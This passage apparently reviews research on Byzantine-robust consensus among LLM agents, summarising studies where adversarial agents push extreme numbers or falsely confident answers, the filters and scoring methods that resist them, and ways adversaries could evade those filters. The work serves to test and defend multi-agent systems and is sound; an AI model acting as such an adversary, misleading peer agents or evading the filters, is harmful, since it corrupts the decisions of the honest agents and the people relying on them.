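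Ordinary software could solve the version of the task without Byzantine agents in one round, for example by having every agent adopt the smallest number. The typed integer made the messages easy to compare, but the models still had to decide how to respond to them.

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) moved part of that decision into code. Their groups had 15 honest agents running a small Llama model, plus a varying number of Byzantine agents that tried to pull the others towards high or low numbers. Each agent broadcast one number per round. Before the numbers reached an honest agent's model, a filter removed the B smallest and B largest, where B is the number of Byzantine agents.

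| Temperature | B = 2, no filter | B = 2, filter | B = 4, no filter | B = 4, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Each figure is the share of ten runs that ended in agreement, so small differences mean little, but the effect of the filter is clear. The test was also easy for the filter, because the Byzantine agents aimed for the extremes that it removes. Anand and Pappas note that an adversary proposing numbers within the honest range could evade it. The method also depends on typed messages, since a list of sentences has no smallest or largest member.

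*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of agents that solve problems together. In one test, four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered every problem in a competition mathematics set on their own. They then exchanged answers with three adversaries that gave a weaker model's answers and claimed complete confidence. The four agents' accuracy fell to 10 percent under an earlier method that relies on each sender's stated confidence, but was 93 percent when each agent itself scored the answers it received. Stated confidence is also a typed field, and binding it would not have made it accurate.

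Lee and colleagues define adversaries to include agents that send inconsistent information to different neighbors, but they tested only falsely confident ones. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, also allow for conflicting messages and use reliable broadcast to handle them. Their simulated adversaries inserted advertisements, changed numbers or gave biased scores.

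| Study | Could adversaries send different messages to different peers? |
|---|---|
| El Mir and colleagues | No, each player broadcast one word |
| Berdoz and colleagues | No, the rules barred it |
| Anand and Pappas | No, each agent broadcast one number |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes by definition, but the tests did not include it |
| Jo and Park | Yes in the model, but the simulated adversaries did not try it |

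A direct test would run the same group twice, first with an adversary that must send everyone the same number and then with one that may send 10 to half the group and 40 to the rest. Equivocation might matter even with Anand and Pappas's filter. When every agent broadcasts, the honest agents see nearly the same filtered list, which makes it easier for them to choose the same number, but an equivocating adversary could give them different lists.
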